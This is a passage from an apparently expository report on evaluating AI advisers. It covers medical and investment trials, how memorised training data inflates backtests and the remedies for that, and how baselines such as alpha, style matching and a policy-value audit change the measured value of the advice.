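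Baldinger estimates that the chatbot reduced investors' "return loss" by 43 basis points, or $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio. Return loss is the extra return an investor could expect from a better-diversified portfolio with the same risk. Someone who owns only three companies' shares risks one of them collapsing, but can't expect a higher return for taking that risk. The less diversified portfolios improved most, by 101 basis points.

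These are expected returns, and some investors will have sold a stock that then rose sharply. But returns are so noisy, as Wang's replays showed, that a gain of 0.43% a year would take a very long time to show up in investors' actual returns, so it makes sense to measure diversification instead. Anyone who doubts the theory behind diversification will find the 0.43% gain less convincing than the 7.6 points.

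### Slow trials and old models

Trial results, like live records, often describe models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the Penda trial tested it on patients in 2025, and the results appeared in the summer of 2026. Agweyu and colleagues accept that newer models may do better.

Whether this matters depends on what went wrong. In Bean's study, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone, so a model with more medical knowledge would have little room to improve, but one that was better at questioning patients might help much more. If the uneven results in Kenya come from which suggestions owners carry out, they may also persist with newer models, although a newer adviser might steer struggling owners away from the suggestions that hurt them.

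Some trials are also much quicker and cheaper than the Penda one. Luettgau and colleagues recruited all their participants within eight days in July 2025 and had invited them back by the end of the month. Greubel and colleagues ran their experiment in April and May 2026 and had a paper by August. They paid participants £4.46 each on average, or about £16,500 in total. But speed and low cost usually come from measuring something less important, such as a choice between two imaginary funds in a 14-minute session.

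Short follow-ups can miss harm as well as benefit. Two weeks may be too short for better care to prevent a second illness, and two months may be too short for a new product to pay for itself or bankrupt a shop. Researchers could ask participants for permission to look up their medical or bank records years later. But the groups would become less distinct over time as people in the control group started using chatbots.

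Bank or trading records would also reduce reliance on self-reports. The 75.6% who told Luettgau and colleagues that they had followed GPT-4o's advice may include people who remembered wrongly or wanted to seem cooperative. Baldinger could see the trades. Gupta reports that, within ten trading days, investors acted on 36% of replies that recommended buying, though some might have bought the same fund anyway.

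The companies that run chatbots are best placed to run large trials cheaply, because they can randomly delay a new version for some users. The change of instructions in December 2025 was close to such a trial. If the platform had changed the instructions for a randomly chosen half of its users, any year-end effects would have been the same in both halves, and the difference between the halves would have shown the effect of the recommendations.

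## Whether a model can be tested on a past it has read about

Replays avoid the long wait for live records and trials, but the most serious objection to them is that the model may have learned what happened next from its training data. An evaluator can't prevent this by dating every headline correctly and cutting off the internet.

Look-ahead bias occurs when information from after a decision inflates a score. Model memory is the form of this bias that comes from the model's training rather than from what the evaluator shows it.

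### How the future gets in

In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 part of Zoom's September 2019 call with investors and asked it to predict the company's risks for 2020. The answer mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic, which hadn't started. They did the same with 1,000 companies' calls from that autumn, and "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, even though they had told the model to consider only what was known at the time of the call.

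A model's memory of later events can change its judgement without leaving any sign, unlike a mention of a disease that didn't exist yet, which is easy to spot. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A reader in 2007 might have called it optimistic, whereas a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash might call it negative, even though the article contains nothing from after 2007.

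Sarkar and Vafa also tested Llama 2 on events that nobody should be able to predict. They gave it the biographies of the two main candidates in US House elections from 2014 to 2022 and asked who was more likely to win. In races decided by margins of 0.5% to 2%, it picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time. Some of this accuracy may have come from the biographies, if their publisher had updated them after the vote.

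Lopez-Lira and his co-authors measured memory more directly, by asking GPT-4o for figures and dates from before and after its training cutoff of October 2023:

| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Closing level of the S&P 500 on a given day | 0.6% average error | 16.9% average error |
| US unemployment rate in a given month | 0.03 points average error | 0.26 points average error |
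| Whether the S&P 500 rose or fell, given its last two closing levels | 80.8% correct | 54.4% correct |
| Year of a set of newspaper headlines | 98.5% correct | 28.8% correct |

The third row is the most worrying for backtests, in which the model is normally given recent prices. A forecaster who could really predict the market's direction on four days out of five could quickly make enormous trading profits. After the cutoff, GPT-4o did little better than chance.

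GPT-4o recalled share prices most accurately for large companies. Over roughly the ten years before the cutoff, its average error for month-end prices was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. Evaluators often test trading agents on the largest US companies, where this recall distorts the results most.

### Telling the model to ignore what came later

The simplest safeguard, instructing the model not to use later information, helps somewhat. When Sarkar and Vafa removed their instruction, the share of answers mentioning COVID-19 rose from 6.8% to 12.2%. But a forecaster in 2019 would not have mentioned it in any answer.

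Lopez-Lira and his co-authors told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked it for US economic growth in each quarter. They counted how often its answer was on the correct side of 2.5%. When the instruction was only in the system message, where developers put standing instructions, the model was correct for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. It was correct for 40% of quarters after its real training cutoff, but there were only a handful of these.

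Repeating the instruction in the user's message had more effect. GPT-4o then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters after 2010, and was correct on 69% of the others. This looks more like a forecaster who doesn't know the future, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the answers alone can't show whether it is one. Training turns everything a model has read into one set of numbers, its parameters, and a prompt doesn't change them. The evaluator wants to know about one model and gets answers from another:

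- **wanted:** the answer of a model with parameters θₜ, trained only on text up to date t
- **observed:** the answer of a model with parameters θ, trained on everything, with an instruction to act like the first model

If a model has read about the events it is tested on, a correct answer could come from recall instead of skill, and a wrong answer could be an imitation of what people at the time would have said instead of a real mistake. Fine-tuning the model to forget those events leaves the same problem, because it may only stop the model from stating the information without removing it.

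This proof rules out certainty, but other evidence can make one explanation much more likely. For example, 98% accuracy on economic growth is so far above what human forecasters achieve that recall is the obvious explanation.

### When knowing the company makes the answer worse

A model's memory of the test period doesn't always make its results look better. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. They simulated buying the shares after good news and betting against them after bad news, for about a day each time. Then they replaced the company's name and products with "Blahblahblah" and repeated the test.

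On headlines from the model's training period, the strategy earned more when the company names were hidden. Glasserman and Lin had expected the original headlines to earn more, since the model could sometimes remember what the shares did next. Memory of the next day's return should only help, so they concluded that the model's general knowledge of the companies had hurt results more than its memory had helped. They call this the distraction effect.

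One example is a neutral headline announcing that Google would report its third-quarter results the next day. A model that had memorized the disappointing results would label the headline bad news, and trading on that label would make money. If the model had learned only that Google did well in 2019, it would label the headline good news, and the trade would lose money.

The effect was strongest for large companies. For headlines from after the training cutoff, the difference between original and masked versions was no longer statistically significant overall, although there was borderline evidence of it for larger companies. Most of the distraction therefore probably came from knowledge of later events, which a model giving live advice wouldn't have. A replay can make an adviser look better or worse than it is, so an evaluator can't correct for memory by lowering every score.

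### Comparing matched periods

The simplest way to find out whether a model remembers an event is to ask it. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) gives a model a prediction-market question that closed before the model's cutoff, and asks it to say whether it recognises the event and, if it does, to give details such as the final score. But a model that fails to recall the event when asked directly may still recall it when a different prompt provides the right cue.

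Another way is to look for a drop in performance at the cutoff. Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, had AI agents trade five large technology stocks in two half-years, one before the models' cutoffs and one after. Holding all five stocks returned about 25% in both periods, which was meant to make them comparable. The table shows how far each strategy finished above or below that return, in percentage points:

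| Strategy | April to September 2021 | July to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Trade at random | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Follow moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

All the language models lost their large advantage. But the last four strategies are simple rules with no memory, and three of them also changed by about ten points. Evidently, two periods in which the market rises by the same amount can suit very different strategies. The models' results fell by more than those of any simple rule, so memory probably explains part of the drop, but we can't tell how much from one pair of half-years and five similar stocks.

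### The recall test, step by step

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, check each decision for memory, so they don't need two comparable periods. If memory inflates a model's forecasts, those forecasts should work best on the days the model remembers. Their main example uses Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data ends in December 2023, and 91,357 news headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023.

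1. **Ask what the model remembers.** The prompt gives a company and a date, and asks whether its shares rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". It sees no headline or price.
2. **Measure how strongly it remembers.** Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each word it could write. The recall score R is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares roughly quadrupled during the day after news of a government loan, the model put about 99.99% on "up".
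3. **Check that the score reflects training.** The average score for 2020 was about 0.88. In 2024, after the cutoff, not one of 7,806 queries scored above 0.0001.
4. **Ask for a forecast.** In a separate prompt, the model reads a headline and calls it good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the shares. Call this F.
5. **Test whether forecasts work better where recall is stronger.** The researchers fit an equation to the next day's returns, in percent:

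return = 0.141·F + 0.162·(F × R) + other terms

When the model's recall score for the day was zero, shares returned 0.141 percentage points more after a good headline than after a neutral one. When the score was at its maximum, the difference was 0.303 points. Without the recall score in the equation, the difference was 0.21 points. Taken at face value, the drop from 0.21 to 0.141 means that about a third of the forecasts' apparent power depended on recall.

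The effect was smaller when the model forecast companies' investment spending from their calls with investors. It seldom claimed to remember those figures, which get much less press coverage than share prices.

Gao and his co-authors also repeated the test on 2024 headlines. The link between recall and accuracy was no longer significant, as expected, but recall scores were so close to zero that the test could hardly have detected one. More informatively, the forecasts still predicted returns after the cutoff, and did so better than before, at 0.44 points per step, so the model could get something useful from headlines. A researcher who had only compared the forecasts from the two periods might have concluded that memory played no part.

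### Remembering an outcome and using it

Jingyu He (2026) points out in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* that the recall score comes from a different prompt than the forecast. A model may be able to recall that a share price rose and still not use that information when given the headline. Or it may fail to recall what happened on that date until the prompt includes the headline.

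The prominence of the events is another possible explanation. The days a model remembers best tend to be dramatic ones, when good and bad news may move prices more anyway. He suggests comparing events of similar prominence, and repeating the test with recall scores for the wrong date or company, which shouldn't produce the same result.

He also shows that the test can miss a perfect leak. Suppose a return is the sum of a part that the headline makes predictable and a surprise, and that the two vary equally. The test looks at the slope, which is how much the actual return rises on average when the forecast rises by one point:

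| How much of the surprise the forecast includes | Slope |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Half | 1.2 |
| All | 1.0 |

A forecaster that copies the answer makes no errors but has the same slope as an honest one. Gao and colleagues state in their June 2026 revision that their result holds only if the slope doesn't fall as recall increases. A positive test is decent evidence of memory, but a negative one doesn't rule it out.

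### Testing only after the cutoff

An evaluator can avoid the problem by using only events that happened after the model's training data ends. A replay then has the main advantage of a live record, as long as searches don't give the model later information. If the stages of training have different cutoffs, the evaluator needs the latest one. The main training data of Llama 2 ended in September 2022, but the data used to fine-tune it ran to July 2023.

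Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff limits the length of the test. A model with a cutoff six months ago can be tested on only six months of history, which may not include a falling market. Older models can be tested over longer periods, but fewer people still use them.

Some researchers run their main test on many years of data from before the cutoff, then run a smaller test on a few months after it as a check. If the scores are similar, they conclude that memory wasn't a problem. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors show that this check is nearly worthless when the later sample is small. Suppose a model gets 60% of yes-or-no forecasts right before its cutoff, entirely through memory, and would get 50% right without it. With 50 forecasts after the cutoff, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so an evaluator could easily miss the drop. Detecting it reliably would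 take about 200 independent forecasts, and an evaluator who had that many could use them as the main test instead.

### Masking names and dates

Masking keeps the long history but is meant to stop the model from recognising it. Wang's blind runs apply masking to prices. In text, software replaces names, dates and sometimes numbers with placeholders. Masking costs little and works with any model.

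But models are very good at guessing what the placeholders stand for. One of Glasserman and Lin's masked headlines reports that "Halo Infinite" will miss the launch of the new "Blahblahblah", which anyone who follows video games would recognise as the Xbox. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors masked the names, places, dates and numbers in the opening remarks from companies' calls with investors, then gave the remarks to GPT-4o. It identified every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, 66% of calls from large companies in general, and 31% from small ones.

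A model is less likely to identify the company from a short text. For the largest tenth of companies, GPT-4o identified the company from a single masked headline 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. But a model can benefit from memory without identifying the company. Recognising that a text comes from early 2020 may be enough.

Masking also removes information that an honest adviser would use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company laying off 10,000 people, which may be a bad sign at a failing retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company. After masking, the two announcements read the same.

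To measure the loss, they had GPT-4o-mini read calls from after its cutoff and estimate the chance that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. The model couldn't have remembered the outcomes, yet it predicted downgrades better from the original text than from the masked text. About 41% of the loss came from masking that removed evidence or led the model to cite a different passage. The rest came from the model citing the same passage but judging its risk differently.

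This seems to contradict Glasserman and Lin, who found that masking improved results. The most likely reason is that Glasserman and Lin's improvement came mostly from headlines within the training period, when a company's name could lead the model to recall misleading knowledge of the company's future. Wu and colleagues mainly tested later text, where the name provides only legitimate background. The two studies also used different models.

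A lower score after masking could therefore mean that the model can no longer recall the outcome, or that it has lost useful context. An evaluator can't tell which without testing the model on events after the cutoff, and if that test is needed anyway, there is much less reason to mask.

### Models trained only up to a date

A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before the decision, so that it can't have memorized what happened afterward. ChronoGPT and DatedGPT are families of such models. DatedGPT has a model for each year from 2013 to 2024, so an evaluator replaying 2016 can use one whose training data ends in 2015. Sarkar and Vafa add that nobody should select the text with hindsight, for example by including only news about companies that later survived.

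The drawback is that these models are small. Each DatedGPT model has about one billion parameters. Gao and his co-authors mention a larger dated model with four billion, but the Llama model in their own test has 70 billion. Developers would have to train a separate model for every test date, which would be extremely expensive at the scale of the best current models.

These small models can't stand in for the model people use, because the test is meant to find out whether that model's advice is worth following. If a small dated model makes money on 2016 headlines, this shows that the headlines contained useful information, but not that a frontier model would have used it well. If the small model loses money, a much more capable one might not have.

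Benhenda's results suggest that a model's size affects how well it does. Three commercial models from PiT-Inference, designed to contain no information from after January 2020, each did about as well in one half-year as in the other. The smallest, with under 10 billion parameters, roughly matched the return from holding all five stocks. The largest, with over 500 billion, beat that return by 6.0 points in 2021 and 7.3 in 2024. If these models are as free of later information as their maker intends, the size problem has a solution. But they are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check what went into them.

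Even a very large model trained only on text from before 2020 would not be quite the same adviser as a current one. Someone who asks a current model about their savings benefits from what it learned about the 2020 crash. A fair replay of 2020 has to exclude that knowledge, so it tests an adviser that has learned less than the one people use today.

### Suppressing memory as the model answers

The remaining approach keeps the frontier model and tries to cancel the effect of its memory while it writes. Merchant and Levy do this with two auxiliary models, which they fine-tune on text that the main model should forget and text that it should keep. They then use the auxiliary models to adjust the main model's scores for each possible next word, without retraining the main model.

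FinCAD, which Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, introduce, needs only the main model. It runs the model on two prompts at once. One contains the financial data and asks for a decision. The other leaves out the data, gives the company and date, and tells the model to recall what happened. FinCAD then combines the two sets of scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) · score with data − α · score from memory

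Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 when given the data, which means a 73% chance of buying. From memory alone, it scores "buy" at 3 and "sell" at 0.5. With α set to 1, the adjusted scores are 1 for "buy" and 1.5 for "sell", and the chance of buying drops to 38%.

Choosing α is difficult because subtracting too much would damage legitimate reasoning. FinCAD first has the model complete a sentence about which way the shares went after the date. It subtracts more when the model is unusually confident for that company, and when its confidence varies widely from date to date. Consistently rating Nvidia as a strong company is weaker evidence of memorization than sudden certainty about one week in 2016.

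The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on five famous stocks from 2010 to 2020. FinCAD reduced the most affected model's returns by 67.1% on average. When Qwen2.5-14B traded Nvidia shares, $100,000 grew to $1,089,000 without FinCAD and $237,000 with it.

A large drop in returns doesn't prove that FinCAD removed memory, since anything that made the model worse at trading would also reduce them. Simply holding Nvidia would have produced $1,379,000, so the uncorrected model wasn't making especially good use of whatever it remembered. The researchers report that results changed little in 2025, after the models' cutoffs, at least for the three larger models. This shows that FinCAD mostly switches off when there is nothing to remember, but it doesn't show that FinCAD is harmless when it is on. On general tests, most models' average scores barely changed, but one model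 lost 21 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

Its effect on rankings is better evidence. The researchers ranked 11 models by Sharpe ratio in 2010–2020 and again in 2025. If the earlier test measures lasting skill, the two rankings should agree. They summarised the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and averaged it over every possible group of seven models:

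| Treatment of the 2010–2020 test | Rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |
| Masking | 0.547 |
| Instruction to ignore later events | 0.482 |

FinCAD was the only treatment that improved the match, but the improvement was small and came from one run per model and a single later year. It also depended on Qwen2.5-14B, which ranked second in the early period and seventh in 2025. With that model excluded, FinCAD no longer helped. The correlation of 0.779 without any treatment suggests that a contaminated backtest can rank models fairly well even when their returns are inflated.

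FinCAD also requires access to a model's word-by-word scores, which many commercial services restrict, and nobody has yet shown that it works on frontier models.

### Two versions of the same model

None of these studies knows how well the same model would have done without its memory. A developer could find out by taking a model, training it further on more recent text, and giving both versions the same replay. The newer version may also have improved in other ways, so the replay should include a second period that neither version has read about. This is the difference-in-differences method again. In the made-up results below, the older version's training data ends in December and the newer version's ends the following June:

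| | Spring forecasts correct | Autumn forecasts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 54% | 54% |
| Newer version | 66% | 57% |
| **Gain** | **+12 points** | **+3 points** |

The newer version's training data covers the spring but not the autumn. If general improvement adds 3 points in both seasons, the other 9 points of its spring gain come from memory. Detecting an effect of that size would take just under 1,000 independent forecasts per season, or fewer if the two versions tend to make the same mistakes.

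The same experiment would show which remedies work. An effective remedy should lower the newer version's spring score to about 57% without changing its autumn score. If masking or FinCAD did that across several models and subjects, people who accept only live records would have much less reason to reject replays. If no remedy did, evaluators would have to limit replays to events after the cutoff, or to decisions whose outcomes never appeared in training data, such as a homeowner's private repair bills.

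## What the advised result should be compared with

Removing a model's memory from a replay makes the outcome of following its advice more trustworthy. But the measured value of that advice also depends on the baseline, and an evaluator can reverse the conclusion about whether it helped by choosing a different one.

The homeowner who followed the chatbot's advice on four faults paid an average of $550 per fault. The table compares this with six alternatives for the same faults. We assume that half of all households with such faults call a repairer, and that a handyman charges $80 to look at a fault and always judges it correctly.

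| Compared with | Cost per fault | Value of the chatbot's advice | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | $1,000 | +$450 | Is the advice better than ignoring the problem? |
| The homeowner's habit of always calling | $200 | −$350 | Should this homeowner start following the chatbot? |
| A simple rule: ignore noises, call about everything else | $150 | −$400 | Does anyone need a chatbot for this? |
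| The average household | $600 | +$50 | Would a typical household gain? |
| The handyman | $180 | −$370 | Should the chatbot replace a human adviser? |
| The best possible choice each time | $100 | −$450 | How much could the advice improve? |

All six figures are correct, but a developer who advertised savings of $450 per fault would mislead this homeowner.

In investing, the equivalent of the average household is an index. It holds companies in proportion to their market value, so its return is roughly the average return on a dollar invested in the market, before costs.

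The rule about noises does so well partly because it was written to fit these four faults. A simple rule is a fair comparison only if the evaluator chose it before seeing the outcomes.

Comparing the advised result with the best possible one is useful mainly where a good adviser could come close, as a plumber could with a leak. In the stock market, the best choice was whichever share rose most, and we learn almost nothing about an adviser from their failure to pick it. For savings advice, economists can instead calculate the best plan for a simulated lifetime.

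### What the client would have done

Someone deciding whether to take advice should usually compare it with what they would otherwise do, but researchers rarely know what that is. In *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, Chalmers and Reuter (2020) estimated it for clients of brokers, who earn commission on the investments they recommend.

They studied a retirement plan for employees of Oregon's public universities. Until November 2007, new members could invest through a firm whose brokers gave advice face to face. The plan then stopped offering that firm to new members and added a provider whose default was a target-date fund, which moves from stocks towards bonds as the investor nears retirement.

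Members who chose brokers tended to be younger, less educated and lower paid than those who invested alone, and were less likely to work in an economics department or business school. The portfolios of members who invested alone were therefore a poor guide to what the brokers' clients would have done without one. Chalmers and Reuter instead used these characteristics to predict which later members would have wanted a broker. Of the quarter most likely to want one, 47.5% put their money in a target-date fund, compared with 28.7% of the quarter least likely to.

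The brokers' clients had lower returns after fees, and lower Sharpe ratios, than they would have had in target-date funds. In their 2018 draft, Chalmers and Reuter put the brokers' fees at 0.90% a year, which accounted for about half of the risk-adjusted shortfall.

Before 2007, however, the main alternative to the brokers put members in a money market fund by default, which is very safe but earns little. Among members who seemed likely to want a broker, those who used one took noticeably more market risk than those who didn't. Over a working life, that extra risk would usually bring a higher return. The same brokers might therefore have been worth their fees to someone who would otherwise have left everything in the money market fund.

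The evidence for that benefit is weaker than the evidence against the brokers, because members who chose not to use a broker may have been more cautious. But the same reasoning applies to an AI adviser that tells people to buy a diversified fund. Its advice could be valuable to someone with all their savings in cash and worth nothing to someone whose employer has already put them in such a fund.

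### Simple rules and the right index

Comparing an adviser with a simple rule can show that its apparent skill is just a habit that happened to make money. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, used the data from rta-bench-1 to test AI agents before 598 earnings announcements, in which large companies report their profits. The agents could buy the company's shares, bet against them or do nothing. Wang compared the agents with simple rules, including one that bought before every announcement.

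That rule earned 18.1 basis points per announcement after costs. The agents mostly made the same trades. Llama 3.2 3B bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements, and 97% of GPT-5.6 Luna's trades were purchases. Across the four models that Wang tested on every announcement, the alpha of the agent's main version ranged from 12.6 basis points below the rule's to 2.9 above it. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, did at least as well as the agents without using any news.

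The rule earned 71.2 basis points per announcement in 2020 and lost 32.6 in 2026. An evaluator who compared the agents with doing nothing could have judged them skilled in 2020 and harmful in 2026, even though they made much the same bet in both years.

The index used for comparison should also contain the same stocks that the adviser could choose from. Otherwise, the adviser gets credit for a selection it didn't make. Wang looked for profits in the days and weeks after 11 types of news, each good or bad, over four holding periods, which made 88 combinations. Compared with a fund tracking the S&P 500, 14 combinations had returns large enough to look statistically significant. Compared with the average of the 56 stocks in the test, only four did, which is about what chance would produce. Those 56 companies are today's largest, so they tended to beat the S&P 500 whatever the news.

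### Exposure and alpha

Even the right index can be a misleading comparison if the adviser takes more or less risk than the index does. To allow for this, an evaluator fits an equation to the adviser's returns over many days, months or years:

return above the risk-free rate = α + β · (market's return above the risk-free rate) + error

This is a simpler version of Wang's equation, with the market as the only exposure. The error is whatever else happened in a particular period, and it averages to zero.

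Suppose a cautious adviser keeps 60% of a client's money in cash, which pays 4% a year, and the rest in stocks. The adviser is slightly bad at picking stocks, which costs the client 1% of the whole portfolio each year.

| | Rising market | Falling market |
|---|---|---|
| Market's return | +20% | −20% |
| Adviser's return | +9.4% | −6.6% |
| Adviser minus market | −10.6 points | +13.4 points |
| 40% in an index fund, 60% in cash | +10.4% | −5.6% |
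| Adviser minus this mix | −1 point | −1 point |

Applying the equation to both years gives the right answer, whereas someone who saw only the falling market would think the adviser was brilliant. When the market's return above cash drops from +16 to −24 points, the adviser's drops from +5.4 to −10.6. That is a 16-point change for a 40-point change in the market, so beta is 0.4. In the good year, exposure to the market therefore explains 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 points of return above cash, but the adviser earned only 5.4, so alpha is −1.

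Alpha compares the return from following the advice with the return on a mix of cash and an index fund, chosen to carry the same market risk. The comparison is demanding but fair, because anyone can buy such a mix without an adviser.

In one of Wang's replays, Claude Haiku 5.5 beat the S&P 500 fund by 20 points in 2022, but its beta was 0.01 and its alpha was zero, so it had done about as well as cash. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the fund by about ten points, yet its average alpha that year was −8.9%. Both alphas are too uncertain to be good measures of the models' skill, but they show that a lead over the index can be weak evidence of skill.

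Jensen's *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964* (1968) introduced alpha as a test of whether fund managers could predict prices. The 115 funds in his sample had an average beta of 0.84, so comparing them directly with a rising market would have been unfair to them. After allowing for this, he found an average alpha of −1.1% a year. Buying stocks at random and holding them should give an alpha of about zero before costs. When Jensen added back all expenses except trading commissions, the average was still −0.4%.

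A manager might also raise and lower beta, holding more stocks before the market rises and fewer before it falls. Jensen argued that success at this would show up as a positive alpha, and that his method would, if anything, exaggerate it. An adviser who is always cautious does not get a positive alpha for that caution.

### Matching each stock with similar ones

An adviser can also earn more than the market by following a style, such as buying small companies or recent winners. Wang's equation accounts for this by adding more exposures. *Measuring Mutual Fund Performance with Characteristic-Based Benchmarks* (Daniel, Grinblatt and colleagues, 1997) instead compares each stock a fund held with a group of similar stocks.

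Wermers, in *Mutual Fund Performance*, explains the procedure:

1. Every June, sort US stocks into five groups by the companies' total market value.
2. Divide each group into five by book-to-market ratio, which is a company's value in its accounts divided by its market value. A high ratio means that the shares are cheap relative to the accounts.
3. Divide each of those groups into five by the stock's return over the previous 12 months. This makes 125 groups.
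4. Over the next quarter, subtract the average return of a stock's group from the stock's own return, giving larger companies more weight in the group's average.
5. Average the differences, weighting each by the share of the portfolio in that stock.

Selection = Σ w · (R − Rᵇ), where w is a stock's share of the portfolio, R is the stock's return and Rᵇ is its group's return.

Suppose someone follows an adviser's suggestion to put half their money in each of two stocks. The first returns 8% and its group of similar stocks returns 9%, while the second returns 4% and its group returns 1%. The portfolio returns 6%, three points more than an index that returned 3%. The two groups averaged 5%, so two of those points came from the stocks' style and only one from choosing these stocks over similar ones.

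Matching each recommended stock with similar companies requires a record of the recommendations, which is available when an AI adviser's answers are logged. Matching also adjusts immediately when an adviser changes style, whereas a regression needs enough returns from before and after the change to detect it. Matching can change the result considerably. The daily stock picks that Carlin and his co-authors collected beat the S&P 500, but their lead shrank by more than half when they were compared with similar companies.

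Daniel and colleagues applied the method to more than 2,500 funds from 1975 to 1994. They found some skill at picking stocks, especially among aggressive growth funds, but none at moving into a style when it was about to do well. Wermers studied the same period and found that the stocks held by funds beat the market by 1.3 percentage points a year. About 0.7 points came from picking stocks that did better than others in the same groups, and 0.55 to 0.6 from style. The funds' investors still earned a point less than the market, because of costs and because the funds also held cash and bonds.

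Wermers leaves investors to decide whether managers deserve credit for their investment style. An investor who could buy a cheap fund with the same style has little reason to pay a manager for it, but an investor who would never have thought of that style might still be better off with the manager.

Researchers don't agree on the best way to allow for style. Chan, Dimmock and Lakonishok applied several common methods to the same managers and found that the managers' estimated skill varied widely depending on the method. Some of the methods academics use most tracked returns poorly. Cremers, Petajisto and Zitzewitz found that models built from market indices, which are closer to what practitioners use, worked better than standard academic ones. An evaluator should therefore choose a method before seeing the results, and check whether a second method leads to the same conclusion.

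### The Agent Policy-Value Audit

Matching stocks is not enough when an adviser changes someone's existing decisions. If most of the available investments rise, an adviser that often says "buy" will beat a baseline that often does nothing, even if the adviser chooses at random. *Agent Policy-Value Audit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the benefit of making such changes from the benefit of making them in the right cases.

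In the homeowner example, the baseline is to call a repairer for every fault. The chatbot changed three of the four decisions from calling to waiting, and left the homeowner $350 per fault worse off.

Waiting instead of calling saves $200 if the fault is harmless and loses $1,800 if it is serious. Two of the faults were harmless and two were serious, so changing from calling to waiting loses $800 on average. Three such changes chosen at random would lose an average of $2,400, or $600 per fault. The chatbot lost $350 per fault, which is $250 better than choosing at random. With only four faults, this could easily be luck, since half of the possible ways to place the three changes do as well.

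The audit does the same with trades. A position is 1 for owning a stock, −1 for betting against it and 0 for neither. If aᴬ is the agent's position in an event, aᴮ is the baseline's, r is the stock's return and N is the number of events:

- **total benefit:** V = (1/N) · Σ (aᴬ − aᴮ) · r
- **benefit of the mix of changes:** C = the average of V when the same changes land on random events
- **benefit of choosing the events:** S = V − C

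A random change can be placed only on an event where it would be the same type of change. For example, a change from no position to buying must be placed on an event where the baseline had no position. Wang's test with random stocks is similar, but the audit also accounts for what the baseline would have done.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 723 earnings announcements by 44 US consumer companies from 2020 to 2024. The baseline was a fixed rule that traded on a statistical forecast. The agent, built on Llama 3.3 70B, saw the forecast and the rule's choice, read posts about the company on X and Reddit, and could overrule the rule. It did so 310 times. Returns cover three days around each announcement and exclude market and style exposure. They are in basis points per change:

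| Change made by the agent | Number | Actual result | Average if placed at random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no position to buying | 294 | +47.7 | +67.4 | −19.7 |
| From no position to betting on a fall | 8 | +145.1 | −67.4 | +212.5 |
| Other changes | 8 | −522.8 | −79.4 | −443.4 |
| **All changes** | **310** | **+35.5** | **+60.1** | **−24.6** |

Multiplying by 310/723 gives a figure per event, because the other 413 events contribute nothing. The agent's changes added 15.2 basis points per event, with the mix of changes contributing +25.8 and the choice of events −10.6. So the agent made money by buying more often than the rule did, but would on average have made more by choosing those purchases at random.

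This is weak evidence that the agent was worse than chance, because about a third of random placements did even worse. It doesn't rule out modest skill either, because the study would have reliably detected a selection benefit only if it had been at least about 142 basis points per change.

Most of the events came before the agent's training cutoff of December 2023, but any memory of them doesn't seem to have helped it choose. On the 166 events from 2024, its choices looked better than average rather than worse, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

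### How often the audit finds skill that isn't there

To check the method, Chen and colleagues simulated 5,000 agents with no skill. Each made the same numbers and types of changes as the real agent, but applied them to the real events at random. A standard test of whether the total benefit was above zero wrongly identified 11.6% of them as skilled. The audit wrongly identified 5.3%, close to the 5% error rate that both tests were designed to allow.

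More data makes the standard test worse. As the number of events grows, the margin of error shrinks, but the average benefit of the random purchases stays above zero, so the test is more likely to detect that benefit and count it as skill. In some simulations with larger effects or more frequent trading, it classified up to 88% of unskilled agents as skilled, while the audit misclassified between 4% and 7%.

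The audit is slightly worse than the standard test at detecting real skill. In simulations by Chen and colleagues of agents that picked rising stocks for 60% of their switches to buying, the audit detected the skill 78% of the time and the standard test 85%.

These error rates depend on the assumption, called exchangeability, that an agent without skill is equally likely to make its changes in any of the eligible events. A real agent might prefer companies that people discuss a lot online. This preference could look like skill in the audit if those companies had unusually high returns, or hide real skill if they had low returns.

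Nobody can verify this assumption from the trades alone, but an evaluator can make it more plausible by reassigning changes only within the same year or company. Chen and colleagues did both, and the agent's result still ranked below those of most random placements.

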